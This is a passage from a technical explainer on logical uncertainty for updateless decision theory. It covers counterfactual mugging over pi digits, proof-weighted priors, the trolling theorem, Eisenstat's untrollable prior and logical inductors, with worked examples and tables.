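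UDT 1.5 adopts only the first change. Another of Dai's examples shows what this leaves out. A predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts that it will take one box only if the simulated agent chooses one box within that time. The real agent has 10²⁰⁰ free steps. If it spends 10¹⁵⁰ of them looking for the best program, the simulation runs out of time, and the agent loses the prize whichever program it finds. Dai left the details of UDT2 open and, when reposting it, was no longer very happy with it.

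### The mugging and a plain bet

Slepnev wanted an agent that pays Omega but computes the digit if someone offers a plain bet on it. Take two theories with equal weight, PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". For the plain bet, suppose the agent can bet $100 at even odds on either parity. For the mugging, suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega edits the agent's program so that the digit counts as even, then checks whether the program pays. If the relevant proofs have equal weight in the two theories, the programs are worth the following:

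| Problem | Program | Theory with "even" | Theory with "odd" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mugging | Compute the digit and pay only if it is odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Plain bet | Bet on even | $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Plain bet | Bet on odd | −$100 | $100 | $0 |
| Plain bet | Compute the digit and bet on the result | $100 | $100 | $100 |

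Because the agent compares programs, it finds one that wins the plain bet under both theories, and each theory has a short proof that it wins. PA has a single proof, covering all positions, that a standard routine for computing digits of pi returns the right parity. In the theory with the axiom "the digit is odd", the routine must therefore return "odd", so the program wins its bet. The same argument works for "even". The length of these proofs hardly depends on how far out the digit is, because they don't include the computation itself.

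The result for the mugging depends on how Omega makes its prediction, which Slepnev's notes don't specify. If Omega ran the program unaltered, UDT 1.5 would prefer computing the digit to paying whenever asked, a preference Dai shared in 2009. The theories determine the digit, but someone still has to write Omega's test into the world program.

### Odds that depend on the length of proofs

Equal weights on the theories don't guarantee equal odds on the digit. The notes do no calculation of this kind, but the consequences follow from their definition. Suppose that proofs that paying leads to −$100 have twice the total weight of proofs that it leads to $10,000. The definition then gives the loss a probability of 2/3 and the win 1/3, and paying is worth

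2/3 × (−$100) + 1/3 × $10,000 ≈ $3,267.

If the proofs that the agent loses $100 have more than 100 times the weight of the proofs that it wins $10,000, paying has a negative value and the agent refuses. If each extra bit halves a proof's weight and each outcome has only one relevant proof, the agent refuses when the proof of winning is at least seven bits longer, since 2⁷ = 128. A gap that large seems likely, because a proof of losing only has to cover the payment, while a proof of winning also has to cover Omega's examination of the program. Slepnev writes that the algorithm solves the mugging "given a suitable prior", which here would have to give the "odd" theory enough extra weight to offset its longer proofs.

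A simple repair would be to compute the probabilities within each theory first, then average them using the theories' weights. Paying would then be worth $4,950 regardless of proof length. But the repair has two problems if the list also includes PA with no extra axiom. In plain PA, any proof of what paying leads to has to compute the digit, which makes the proof long. Slepnev's definition gives such a proof almost no influence, but the repair would count plain PA as much as each of the other two theories. Since the digit is actually even, two of the three theories would then imply a loss, and the value of paying would again be about $3,267. The agent would also have to find the long proof to calculate this value, and would learn the digit by doing so.

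### Which theories, and with what weights

The notes leave both choices open. An agent that might face bargains over any of 100 different digits would need about 10³⁰ theories, one for every combination of parities. Slepnev was also unsure whether weights on theories should be separate from the weights UDT already gives to world programs, or whether a single kind of uncertainty could cover both.

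The choice of theories matters even for problems that don't involve a digit. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, outputting 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent, and PA proves only the misleading conclusion that outputting 1 yields 0. Sampling proofs from PA alone would therefore assign probability 1 to a payoff of 0. Proof sampling would favour 10 if we added the axiom that PA is consistent, as *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* did for its own scoring rule, but this requires someone to know which axiom to add.

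Theories with short contradictions cause a different problem. Suppose the "odd" theory has a contradiction short enough to prove every outcome of every program in 190 bits, while the direct proofs in both theories take 200. Each quick proof then weighs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much as a direct one. With −$100, $0 and $10,000 as the possible outcomes, the quick proofs imply that paying and refusing are both worth $3,300. The direct proofs still make paying the better choice, but its advantage shrinks from $4,950 to about $3. A 1% increase in the weight of the quick proofs that refusing leads to $10,000 would raise the value of refusing by about $22 and reverse the choice. If the quick proofs took 1,200 bits, they would weigh 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as the direct ones and make no practical difference.

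The prior should therefore include only theories whose contradictions are hard to find. This fits Slepnev's idea that the prior should reflect what the AI's creators didn't yet know, since they would have noticed a short contradiction. But somebody has to decide how much searching the creators should have done, just as Fallenstein had to choose a number of theorems. Demski's *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015) suggests treating the result of each consistency check as random and choosing a policy that responds to these results as it would to observations.

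One reader of the 2014 post on evidence logic would have preferred to decide first what properties the probabilities should have, then build something with those properties. Demski took that approach in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. He kept UDT 1.5's search over programs but replaced its prior, because he didn't see how the original prior would give him the properties he wanted. Slepnev replied that he wasn't too attached to the original prior.

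## Do the beliefs settle as theorems arrive?

Demski wanted a logical prior under which a proof changes an agent's beliefs in the same way whether the agent finds the proof itself or learns that another computer has found it. With the earlier priors, the source seemed to matter, and Christiano had found a case where this lets a weak agent learn faster than a powerful one.

### The paradox of ignorance

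Christiano described this case, which he called the paradox of ignorance, in a 2014 MIRI report on probabilities for mathematical sentences. Demski retells it in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*. Two agents want to know whether a general claim is true, such as that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They have the same prior and axioms, but one has far more computing power. Suppose the claim is true but Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove it. Both agents can use a machine that checks the claim for any number they choose, but it takes longer for larger numbers.

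The weak agent can ask the machine about small numbers and learn from each answer. The strong agent proved the small cases while computing its prior, so it already assigns them probability 1 and learns nothing from the machine's answers about them. It has to wait for the answers about large numbers, which come slowly.

Suppose both agents initially give the claim a probability of 10% and think that each new number would have a 90% chance of passing even if the claim were false. After 50 favourable answers, the weak agent gives the claim a probability of about 96%. The strong agent has proved the same 50 cases. If its prior incorporates those proofs without raising the probability of the general claim, that probability is still 10%.

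*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues, however, that the strong agent is right to treat the small cases as weaker evidence for the general claim, because it knows other reasons why each one is true and so has less need of the general claim to explain them. One reply is that this holds if a single reason explains the first few cases and doesn't extend to later ones. But if every case has its own unrelated reason, each new true case makes the coincidence larger, and this should make the general claim more probable. The reply fits Christiano's example better, since the strong agent believes each case only because it did that particular calculation.

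The same reply points out that the strong agent's prior can't simply be the weak agent's prior plus some extra facts, because ordinary updating on those facts would have raised the probability of the general claim. The strong agent must also have come to think that the small cases are poor evidence for that claim.

### Two ways to learn the same sentence

Demski and Garrabrant had noticed a more general version of the difficulty, which they called the two-update problem. An agent can learn a sentence by updating on it in the usual way, or by adding it to its axioms and rebuilding its prior. With every prior they considered, the two methods led to different beliefs.

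Take a process like the one behind Demski's 2012 prior, but let it draw only four sentences, A, B and their negations, all equally likely. With no axioms, it makes A and B true or false independently, each with probability 1/2. Now the agent learns "A or B". Updating removes the case where both are false, and A is true in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability is 2/3. If "A or B" is an axiom from the start, the outcome depends on which sentence the process draws first:

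| First sentence drawn | Chance of drawing it | Chance that A is then true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1 |
| not A | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| not B | 1/4 | 1, because the axiom forces A |

The probability of A is now 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8.

Demski thought it missed the point to define the beliefs that follow from an axiom as whatever updating on it gives. His reason was that a program that approximates the prior still has to take in proofs as it finds them, and that step didn't look like updating in any of the priors studied.

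*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* takes the opposite approach, starting with a prior that contains no logic and updating on every proof. The simplest such prior gives each sentence a probability of 1/2, independently of all the others. As with Fallenstein's uniform prior, a proof that a sentence φ implies some new sentence halves the odds of φ, and a proof that some new sentence implies φ doubles them. The agent can always find more proofs of both kinds, since φ implies "φ or ψ" and "φ and ψ" implies φ for any ψ. The probability of φ can settle only at 0 or 1, and if PA neither proves nor refutes φ, the order of the proofs can determine which.

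Demski next considered weighting each complete list of answers by the chance that a random program prints it. But no program can print a complete and consistent list that includes PA's axioms, so this prior gives all such lists a total probability of zero, and an agent can't update on an event with zero probability. Fallenstein suggested giving the programs a halting oracle, which makes the update possible, but the resulting prior is too complex for any real program to approximate.

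### A prior that trusts proofs

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* has a prior that can be computed and that updates on proofs in the ordinary way. It uses two definitions. A *partition of truth* is a finite set of sentences of which exactly one is true. Write Π for such a set, with members φ₁ to φₖ, and [Π] for the sentence saying that exactly one of them is true. Write □*s* for "PA proves *s*". A prior has a *naturalistic logical update* if, whenever PA really does prove [Π],

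$$P(\varphi_1 \mid \Box[\Pi]) + \dots + P(\varphi_k \mid \Box[\Pi]) = 1.$$

So once the agent learns that PA proves the constraint, its probabilities obey the constraint. Suppose it gives "the digit is even" a probability of 0.5 and "the digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" a probability of 0.3, and treats the two statements as independent. Exactly one of them must be true, but the agent hasn't noticed, so its probabilities sum to 0.8. When it learns that PA proves this, it should rule out the cases in which both or neither is true. If it learns nothing else, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3.

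Demski calls the update naturalistic because the agent conditions on the fact that a proof exists, regardless of who found it. He constructs the prior by drawing random sentences, as in his 2012 prior, but tests for contradictions differently. The process translates each new sentence and all those kept so far into a simpler language that has only "and", "or", "not" and "PA proves that", with letters replacing everything else. It discards the new sentence if the provability logic GLS refutes the translated sentences taken together.

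A provability logic is a set of rules for reasoning about what a theory can prove. GLS contains the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", along with general facts about provability in PA, such as the fact that if PA proves *p* and "*p* implies *q*", it also proves *q*. GLS also contains Löb's theorem and, most importantly here, the principle that whatever PA proves is true. PA can't prove that principle about itself, but there is no conflict with Löb's theorem because the principle is part of the prior, not part of PA. Demski compares using GLS to reasoning about PA from a slightly stronger theory that also assumes PA is consistent.

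The update works because of this principle. Any random theory that contains □[Π] must also contain [Π], so exactly one member of Π is true in it. The more familiar logic GL lacks the principle, so a theory consistent with GL can contain both "PA proves that the digit is even" and "the digit is odd". An agent with a prior based on GL could see a proof about the digit and learn almost nothing about the digit itself. It would have to update directly on "the digit is even", which would give its own theorem prover a special status.

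Demski also objected that a rule of GL leads from any sentence *p* to "PA proves *p*", so the prior would wrongly treat every truth as provable. This objection seems weaker, because the rule applies only to theorems of GL, and the test for contradictions never applies it to the sentences drawn.

Slepnev found it suspicious that the agent would condition on provability instead of truth. Demski replied that an earlier self can foresee its theorem prover producing a proof, but doesn't automatically trust everything a future self will prove. If the designers had built in a rule to believe each statement once it is proved, the earlier self would remove that rule.

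A program can compute the prior because it can always determine whether GLS refutes a combination. To find the probability of φ, it follows the possible random theories until each one contains either φ or its negation. If each of the two has a 1% chance of being drawn each time, at most about one theory in 20,000 still contains neither after keeping 1,000 sentences, so the program can ignore those theories. The tradeoff is that the prior leaves out much simple logic. The translation turns "every *x* equals itself" and "every *y* equals itself" into unrelated letters, although they are the same statement.

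Demski sketched how UDT would use the prior. As in UDT 1.5, the agent looks for the program with the highest expected utility. Part of a program's expected utility comes from worlds where PA proves certain constraints, and that part depends only on the beliefs the agent would have after updating on those constraints. If nobody in other possible worlds simulates the agent as it is in these worlds, the best program acts in them much as an updating agent would. The agent could then take ordinary bets sensibly while still making deals across logically impossible worlds.

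The agent should lose some confidence in a sentence after failing for a long time to prove it, but the prior doesn't ensure this. Demski thought it could if the logic also covered proofs of limited length, but he hadn't shown that a program could still compute the resulting prior. He also hadn't shown that the probabilities would settle as the agent learned more theorems.

### How true theorems can mislead

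The beliefs don't always settle. Demski later proved that a person he called a troll, who chooses which theorems to show the agent and in what order, can drive its belief in many sentences as low or as high as they like without telling it anything false.

The proof is simplest for an agent that updates on the theorems themselves. This version is mainly due to Garrabrant. The agent can have any computable prior that is propositionally coherent and never gives a theorem probability zero. Let *x* be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

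1. There is a theorem *t* that the agent considers at most 50% likely if *x* is true. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could use this to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.
2. Since *t* is a theorem, "*x* implies *t*" is a theorem too. The troll shows the agent a proof of it.
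3. The agent rules out the worlds where *x* is true and *t* is false. These make up at least half the weight it gave to *x*. It rules out no worlds where *x* is false.
4. The odds of *x* therefore fall by at least half. The updated beliefs still meet the conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the trick.

To raise the odds, the troll uses a refutable sentence *c* that the agent considers at least 50% likely if *x* is false. "*c* implies *x*" is a theorem, since a false assumption implies anything, and it removes at least half the weight on worlds where *x* is false. If every step changes the odds by exactly a factor of two, a run might go like this:

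| Theorem shown | Odds of *x* | Probability of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| *x* implies *t*₁ | 1 : 2 | 33% |
| *x* implies *t*₂ | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| *x* implies *t*₃ | 1 : 8 | 11% |
| *c*₁ implies *x* | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| *c*₂ implies *x* | 1 : 2 | 33% |
| *c*₃ implies *x* | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| *c*₄ implies *x* | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| *c*₅ implies *x* | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| *c*₆ implies *x* | 8 : 1 | 89% |

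The theorems give no substantial information about *x*. Each *t* is true whether or not *x* is, but the agent doesn't know this when it learns that *x* implies *t*. People can react similarly to real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Demski remarks that someone who finds this hard to believe may become less confident in the axiom.

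For the GLS prior, the troll targets the statement that PA does not refute *x*. If PA proves "*x* implies *t*" and doesn't refute *x*, it can't refute *t* either, since a refutation of *t* would give a refutation of *x*. The troll picks a *t* that the agent thinks PA is at least 50% likely to refute. If PA does refute *x*, it proves that *x* implies anything, so learning that PA proves "*x* implies *t*" rules out none of the worlds where PA refutes *x*. The odds that PA doesn't refute *x* therefore halve, and the probability of *x* falls too, because *x* can't be true if PA refutes it.

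The troll can always insert more theorems into a sequence of proofs, so the probabilities of some sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves can swing forever between values close to 0 and close to 1. The agent's belief about a digit of pi does settle once the agent computes the digit, but until then the troll can make the agent arbitrarily wrong about it.

Demski worried less about an actual enemy than about the agent's own theorem prover, which might find proofs in a misleading order. Even an unbiased search might find a run of proofs that all count against the same sentence. The theorem doesn't show that every order is bad, but nobody had found a prior of this kind and an order of proofs that together guarantee that beliefs settle.

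### Predicting the troll does not help

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the agent's mistake was ignoring how the troll chose its theorems. If you know someone is picking only the red balls out of a pit, you don't conclude that most of the balls are red. An agent that predicted the troll accurately would find each new theorem unsurprising, so it would hardly change its beliefs.

For this to work, the agent's predictions have to improve quickly enough. Suppose the troll shows "*x* implies *t*ₙ" at step *n*, and that if *x* is true, the agent expects this theorem with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). By step 999 it is 99.9% sure of what comes next. But the odds of *x* shrink by each of these factors in turn, and

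$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{999}{1000} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

If the agent's doubt at step *n* were instead 1/(*n* + 1)², the product of the factors would never fall below 1/2, and the belief would be safe.

Demski showed that no prior based on GLS can keep the product above zero against a troll that works through all the theorems of PA, using each as *t* in turn. The product is the probability the agent gives to all the troll's theorems together, given the assumption about *x*. If it were above zero, the random process behind the prior would have some chance of drawing *x* and all the "*x* implies *t*" sentences. Together these imply every theorem of PA, so the process would have some chance of building a complete and consistent theory that includes PA. No program has any chance of doing this, even if it makes random choices.

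The troll can follow a simple list, even against an agent with much more computing power. The agent is safe if it proves the theorems before the troll presents them, because it then learns nothing new from them. But the order in which the agent proves them can cause the same problem. A prior that predicts the troll well enough must be impossible to compute or break the logical rules. A computable prior that obeys the rules never becomes confident enough of some simple patterns.

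### Demski's doubts about GLS

Demski had required GLS because he thought an earlier self should approve of how a later self uses proofs. After the trolling theorem, he found two faults in that argument.

The first concerned the proofs themselves. His prior tells the agent what to believe if PA proves *x*. But when an earlier self imagines the future, it sees only a machine that appears to have a proof of *x*, and it can imagine this even when PA doesn't prove *x*, so something still has to connect the machine's output to the existence of a proof. If the designers make that connection by hand for the agent's own theorem prover, the update is no longer naturalistic. Demski didn't think this ruled out GLS, but the connection might make GLS unnecessary.

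He had also run together two kinds of approval. An earlier self could require that its later beliefs match its own conditional probabilities exactly, so that it knows how every proof will change its mind. Or it could merely trust the later beliefs, which means that

$$P(x \mid \text{my later probability for } x \text{ is } p) = p.$$

For example, the agent might accept now that if its later self assigns probability 0.9 to the digit being even, then 0.9 is the right probability. It doesn't need to know which proofs will lead the later self there. This trust is enough for the earlier self to approve plans that rely on the later beliefs. The trust requires an exact match only if the earlier self can predict how the later one will react to each proof, which an agent with limited computing power usually can't do.

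So the agent might not need to update on proofs in the ordinary way. Demski suggested that UDT could use a very simple prior that contains little besides trust in a good method of revising beliefs. Without such a prior, researchers had to find a form of ordinary updating that a troll couldn't exploit.

### Treating theorems as random draws

Sam Eisenstat found one in 2018. *An Untrollable Mathematician* starts with Demski's old process and requires only that each new sentence be propositionally consistent with those already drawn. Eisenstat changed the process by treating the sequence of draws as the sequence of theorems the agent will learn. When the first theorem arrives, the agent updates on "this was the first sentence drawn", which is more informative than the fact that the sentence is true. It does the same for each later theorem.

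In the example with A and B, suppose the process can also draw "A or B". If the agent learns "A or B" first, the rest of the sequence develops exactly as if "A or B" had been an axiom, and A has probability 5/8. An ordinary update now gives the same answer as adding an axiom, so the two-update problem disappears.

The change also weakens the troll's trick. In the earlier priors, each possible world already made *x* true or false before the theorem arrived, so "*x* implies *t*" ruled out some of the worlds where *x* was true. In Eisenstat's prior, later draws decide whether *x* is true, and there is always a chance that the very next draw is *x* itself. Let μ(*x*) be the chance of drawing *x* in any one draw. As long as the theorems so far are propositionally consistent with both *x* and its negation,

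$$\mu(x) \le P(x) \le 1 - \mu(\text{not } x).$$

Suppose *x* and its negation each have a 10% chance of coming up in any draw. Whatever the troll shows the agent, the probability of *x* stays between 10% and 90% until the theorems prove or disprove *x*. In the earlier run, seven theorems of the form "*x* implies *t*" would have lowered that probability from 50% to less than 1%.

Beliefs also settle under this prior, even about sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. This happens because new theorems eventually concern only sentences that the process is unlikely to draw before it decides the sentence in question. For example, if a sentence *x* has a 0.1% chance of coming up in any draw, some finite set of sentences includes *x* and leaves only a 0.0005% chance of drawing a sentence outside it. Drawing *x* decides it, if nothing has already, so the process has a better than 99.5% chance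 of deciding *x* before it draws anything outside the set. After enough theorems, the agent knows every logical relation within the set that it will ever learn. Later theorems can only add relations that involve sentences outside the set, so they can hardly change the probability of *x*.

The final beliefs depend on which theorems the agent learns but not on their order. If it learns all the theorems of PA, its beliefs become coherent in the limit, although at every finite stage they satisfy only the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

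Sawin and Demski found that a coherent limit of this kind must give up either certainty about true Π₁ sentences or a reasonable minimum probability for true Π₂ ones. Eisenstat's prior gives up certainty, so the agent never becomes sure that PA is consistent, because the next sentence drawn could always be the negation. In return, every sentence that PA doesn't refute keeps a probability at least as high as the chance of drawing it once.

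### How much protection the bound gives

The chances of drawing each sentence sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. One reader objected that, whatever range of beliefs one wants to rule out, belief in all but finitely many sentences can still swing across it. A sentence with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being drawn could go from nearly certain to nearly impossible and back before the bound had any effect.

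The reader found it unnatural to protect some sentences and not others that are essentially the same, such as the separate cases of a general claim. For example, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ positions in pi whose numbers are 100 digits long, so the average chance of drawing a sentence about the parity of the digit at a given one of them is at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If Omega picks one of these positions at random, the bound almost certainly leaves the troll free to push the agent's belief past the 99% at which paying stops being worthwhile. The agent's beliefs about the digit still settle eventually, but it may have to act long before then.

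Another complaint is that an agent using the prior doesn't learn from the kinds of sentences it has been shown. If a troll shows it a long run of theorems that all bear on *x* in the same way, the agent still expects the next theorem to be a fresh draw from the same fixed distribution. This is why the troll has so little influence on the agent's beliefs, and a supporter of the prior described the method as a bit of a cheat. Another reader thought it clashed with ordinary mathematical judgement. Many computer scientists became more confident that P and NP differ because so many ways they might have been equal failed. Under Eisenstat's prior, theorems don't come from an already fixed mathematical reality, so such failures are weaker evidence.

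*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2018, tries to let the prior learn more. It adds a pool of random checking programs, each of which looks at a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. One program might enforce the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Another might reject any list that contains the negation of something a certain computer has printed, which amounts to trusting the computer. To extend the list of theorems, the process takes these steps:

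1. It draws a new checking program and keeps it if the program accepts all the theorems so far.
2. It draws a sentence and asks every program in the pool whether the list could continue with the sentence or with its negation. It drops programs that run out of time or reject both.
3. If some programs accept only the sentence and others only its negation, it chooses between them at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side.
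4. It drops the programs that lost.

Programs that match the real theorems survive, so their influence should grow over time. Unlike the version of Demski's prior that draws whole lists of claims, this one doesn't involve waiting for a program to print a particular sentence, so it should still be possible to compute its probabilities to any accuracy. The agent also doesn't have to work out every combination of "and", "or" and "not" immediately, which could take a very long time for a complicated formula.

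The post's arguments for these benefits are informal, and problems soon emerged. A checking program that enforces a simplified version of the rules can end up having to reject both a sentence and its negation. Under the prior, a rule that has held so far is then expected to fail one day. Predicting which theorems will appear is also difficult, because the method relies on every sentence or its negation appearing within a predictable time, whereas an agent might reasonably expect to see neither for a very long time.

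Demski later found a limit on such learning. Suppose the agent is certain that a speaker never claims anything false, and becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually list exactly the theorems of PA. Then it must give every theorem a probability above 1/2, including those not yet listed, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A program that computed these probabilities could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is again impossible. So an agent with computable probabilities will never become that confident, however long the speaker lists only theorems.

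### When the agent never updates

An agent that follows UDT with a fixed logical prior doesn't revise the prior when it sees a proof, which gives it some protection from trolls in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the prior gives each parity of a digit a probability of 1/2, and a troll then shows the agent seven theorems, each of which doubles the odds that the digit is even. An updating agent would then refuse to pay Omega. For an agent that judges its policies by the original prior, the policy of paying regardless of which theorems it has seen is still worth $4,950.

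Plain bets are different. The agent's policy has to specify what to do after each series of theorems, and under a prior like Demski's, the best policy acts on the same conditional probabilities that an updating agent would use. So after the seven theorems, the UDT agent will also bet heavily on "even". It chose this policy in advance because the theorems are good evidence under its prior. Keeping the prior fixed protects only decisions whose value depends on what happens in the worlds that the theorems rule out.

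If the agent thinks for a while before choosing a policy, as in policy selection, its fixed prior depends on when it stops thinking. In the run shown in the table, an agent that stopped after three theorems would judge its policies using a probability of 11% for *x*, and one that stopped after nine would use 89%. A different order of proofs could have produced different probabilities at those stages.

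Eisenstat's prior guarantees that the stopping point eventually matters less and less. But an agent bargaining with Omega over a digit of pi must stop while the digit is still undecided, and at that stage the bound permits almost any probability.

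## Can logical induction supply the prior?

Under Eisenstat's untrollable prior, an agent facing Omega can hold almost any belief about an undecided digit of pi. Logical induction, the method behind policy selection, does better in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the parities of hard digits look random to every fast program, logical induction eventually gives "even" a probability of about 1/2, the value Fallenstein's model needed as an assumption.

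### Prices for sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives "the digit is even" a probability of 1/2 will buy or sell that share for 50 cents. It posts new prices every day, while a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

A *trader* is a program that reads the day's prices and returns orders to buy and sell shares. Many of its bets are on undecided sentences, so its holdings have one possible value for each way of making the sentences true or false that fits the proofs so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if the highest possible value grows without limit while the lowest never falls below some fixed debt. A logical inductor is a computable series of price lists that no efficient trader exploits. A trader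 is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose that, for one program after another, the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents each. A trader that sells one share of each gains at least 20 cents every time a proof shows that at most one of them is true. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to avoid this mistake, even for programs that nobody has run.

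Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. They require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that bought one share at any price up to 50 cents and sold one at any higher price would trade at every price. If it instead switched continuously from buying to selling, there would be a price at which it ordered nothing. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and limits what each can lose. It then uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, and so at most $1 over all time.

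### What the market learns

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* argues informally that prices should reflect any pattern a fast program can find, because otherwise a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. For example, if the price of a sentence swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents on every swing, so prices must settle. The limiting prices are coherent, and those of sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes are strictly between 0 and 1.

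Unlike Eisenstat's prior, an inductor also learns from patterns in the theorems it has seen. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the inductor comes to assign each new one a probability near 1 by the time it is listed, however long its proof is. It also learns to treat its later probabilities as more accurate than its current ones, which is hard for a reasoner that relies only on proof.

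For digits of pi, the result depends on how quickly the positions grow. If day *n*'s question is about digit *n*, an efficient trader can compute the answer, so the prices come to match the true digits. If the question is about digit 2ⁿ, no known method is fast enough. If the price of "even" stayed at 90 cents for these digits, a trader that sold one share for each digit would collect 90 cents per share and pay out 50 on average. As long as efficient traders can find no pattern in the parities, the price has to approach 50 cents.

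### Early prices can be almost anything

An updateless agent needs a prior from before it has done much thinking, and these guarantees barely constrain prices at that stage. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing finitely many of a logical inductor's price lists leaves it a logical inductor. The first million lists could be random numbers, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a million days. The algorithm also works with any ordering of the traders, and those that come first have the most influence on early prices.

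If the agent's list prices "even" above about 99 cents, the agent refuses to pay Omega. Another inductor that meets the criterion equally well might price "even" at 50 cents, and the agent would then pay. Demski and colleagues call an inductor's judgements at such an early stage "basically arbitrary". Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and that their algorithm does not make decisions.

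Some early mistakes also last. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* credits Garrabrant with identifying two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical inductors: updatelessness and reasoning about actions the agent does not take. In the five-and-ten problem, an influential early trader might bet that taking the $10 bill would bring less than $5. The agent then takes the $5, so the bet is never tested and the trader never loses its money. Occasionally taking random actions corrects this, as it does in policy selection.

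### Pi has a short program

Garrabrant tried to get a logical prior from a *universal inductor*, which has no theorem prover to learn from. At every stage, its beliefs form an ordinary probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where each position can stand for a sentence. Conditioning it on the theorems of a theory, such as PA, turns it into a logical inductor for that theory. Garrabrant's agent used the universal inductor's distribution to choose a policy, then ran a theorem prover and gave the results to the policy.

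The attempt failed because the inductor can predict pi without knowing any axioms. Consider the string that records the parity of every digit of pi. A short program prints it, and a universal inductor's final beliefs give every string of this kind some positive weight *c*. As the inductor sees more of the string, strings that differ from it drop out, and the total weight of those that still fit falls towards *c*. The probability that all the remaining digits will be pi's is

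$$\frac{c}{\text{weight of all strings that fit so far}},$$

which approaches 1. Once the wrong strings that still fit have only 1% as much weight as the right one, the inductor is 99% sure of every digit to come, however distant.

A string that matches pi except at one position needs a longer program than pi does, because the program has to specify the position. If the position is a typical 100-digit number, writing it down takes about 332 bits. If each bit halves a program's weight, the string with the wrong digit has about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the right one. Omega's $10,000 in that world therefore adds practically nothing to the value of paying.

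Garrabrant concluded that a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, whereas the agent needs to be uncertain about what computations output. He came to see most earlier work on distributions over complete theories as a distraction from this problem.

### Recognising a false digit

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), which grew out of a discussion with Demski, describes the same behaviour and finds that it can be profitable. In its example, the agent has seen the first binary digits of pi and expects Omega to make an offer about a distant digit. If that digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have handed over the $1 on seeing a 0.

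A sufficiently advanced universal inductor already assigns the correct digit a probability near 1. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth nearly $2 and costs almost nothing, since the agent does not expect to see a 0 and have to pay. If the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −$1 and the agent refuses. Over many positions, half of them 1s, the agent averages $1 per offer, twice what it would make by always paying. This is the behavior Dai recommended in 2009, when he thought an agent should win Omega's prize if the digit is 1 and keep its money if it is 0.

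*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that an inductor is very hard to fool about the digit. This is a reply to the objection that if the digit were different, the agent's own calculation would come out differently too, and the agent could not tell that anything was wrong. An inductor's prices combine the work of every efficient trader. Some of these traders compute pi by standard methods, others by encrypted programs, random sampling or algorithms nobody has invented yet. Some check their own work and report an error if a bit changes. Omega would have to falsify all of these calculations and everything connected to them, and eventually all of mathematics.

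Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations. Suppose the true digit is 1 and Omega changes it to 0 for two inductors. The traders behind one compute pi in disguised ways that the edit misses, so that inductor still predicts a 1 and its agent would pay. The traders behind the other use methods that the edit catches, so that inductor predicts a 0 and its agent would refuse. Omega therefore rewards only the first agent because of how the two agents' beliefs are computed. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this is unfair and that Omega is tampering with the agent's prior. Dai had worried about the same thing in ordinary programs, which can store a digit in different places. Inductors make the problem worse because they have so many places to store it.

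### Updating on what Omega leaves unchanged

An agent can still be updateless about some facts and update on others. In another example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the agent can first look at a bit that matches the one in Omega's offer 75% of the time. Paying regardless of what it sees is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 if the first bit is 1, and −$0.25 if it is 0. The agent should therefore look, pay only after a 1, and make $0.625 on average.

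This works only if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. If Omega changes the first bit along with the second, the agent should choose its policy before looking. In general, the agent should update on everything Omega keeps fixed and be updateless about the rest. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it does not quite apply to logical inductors.

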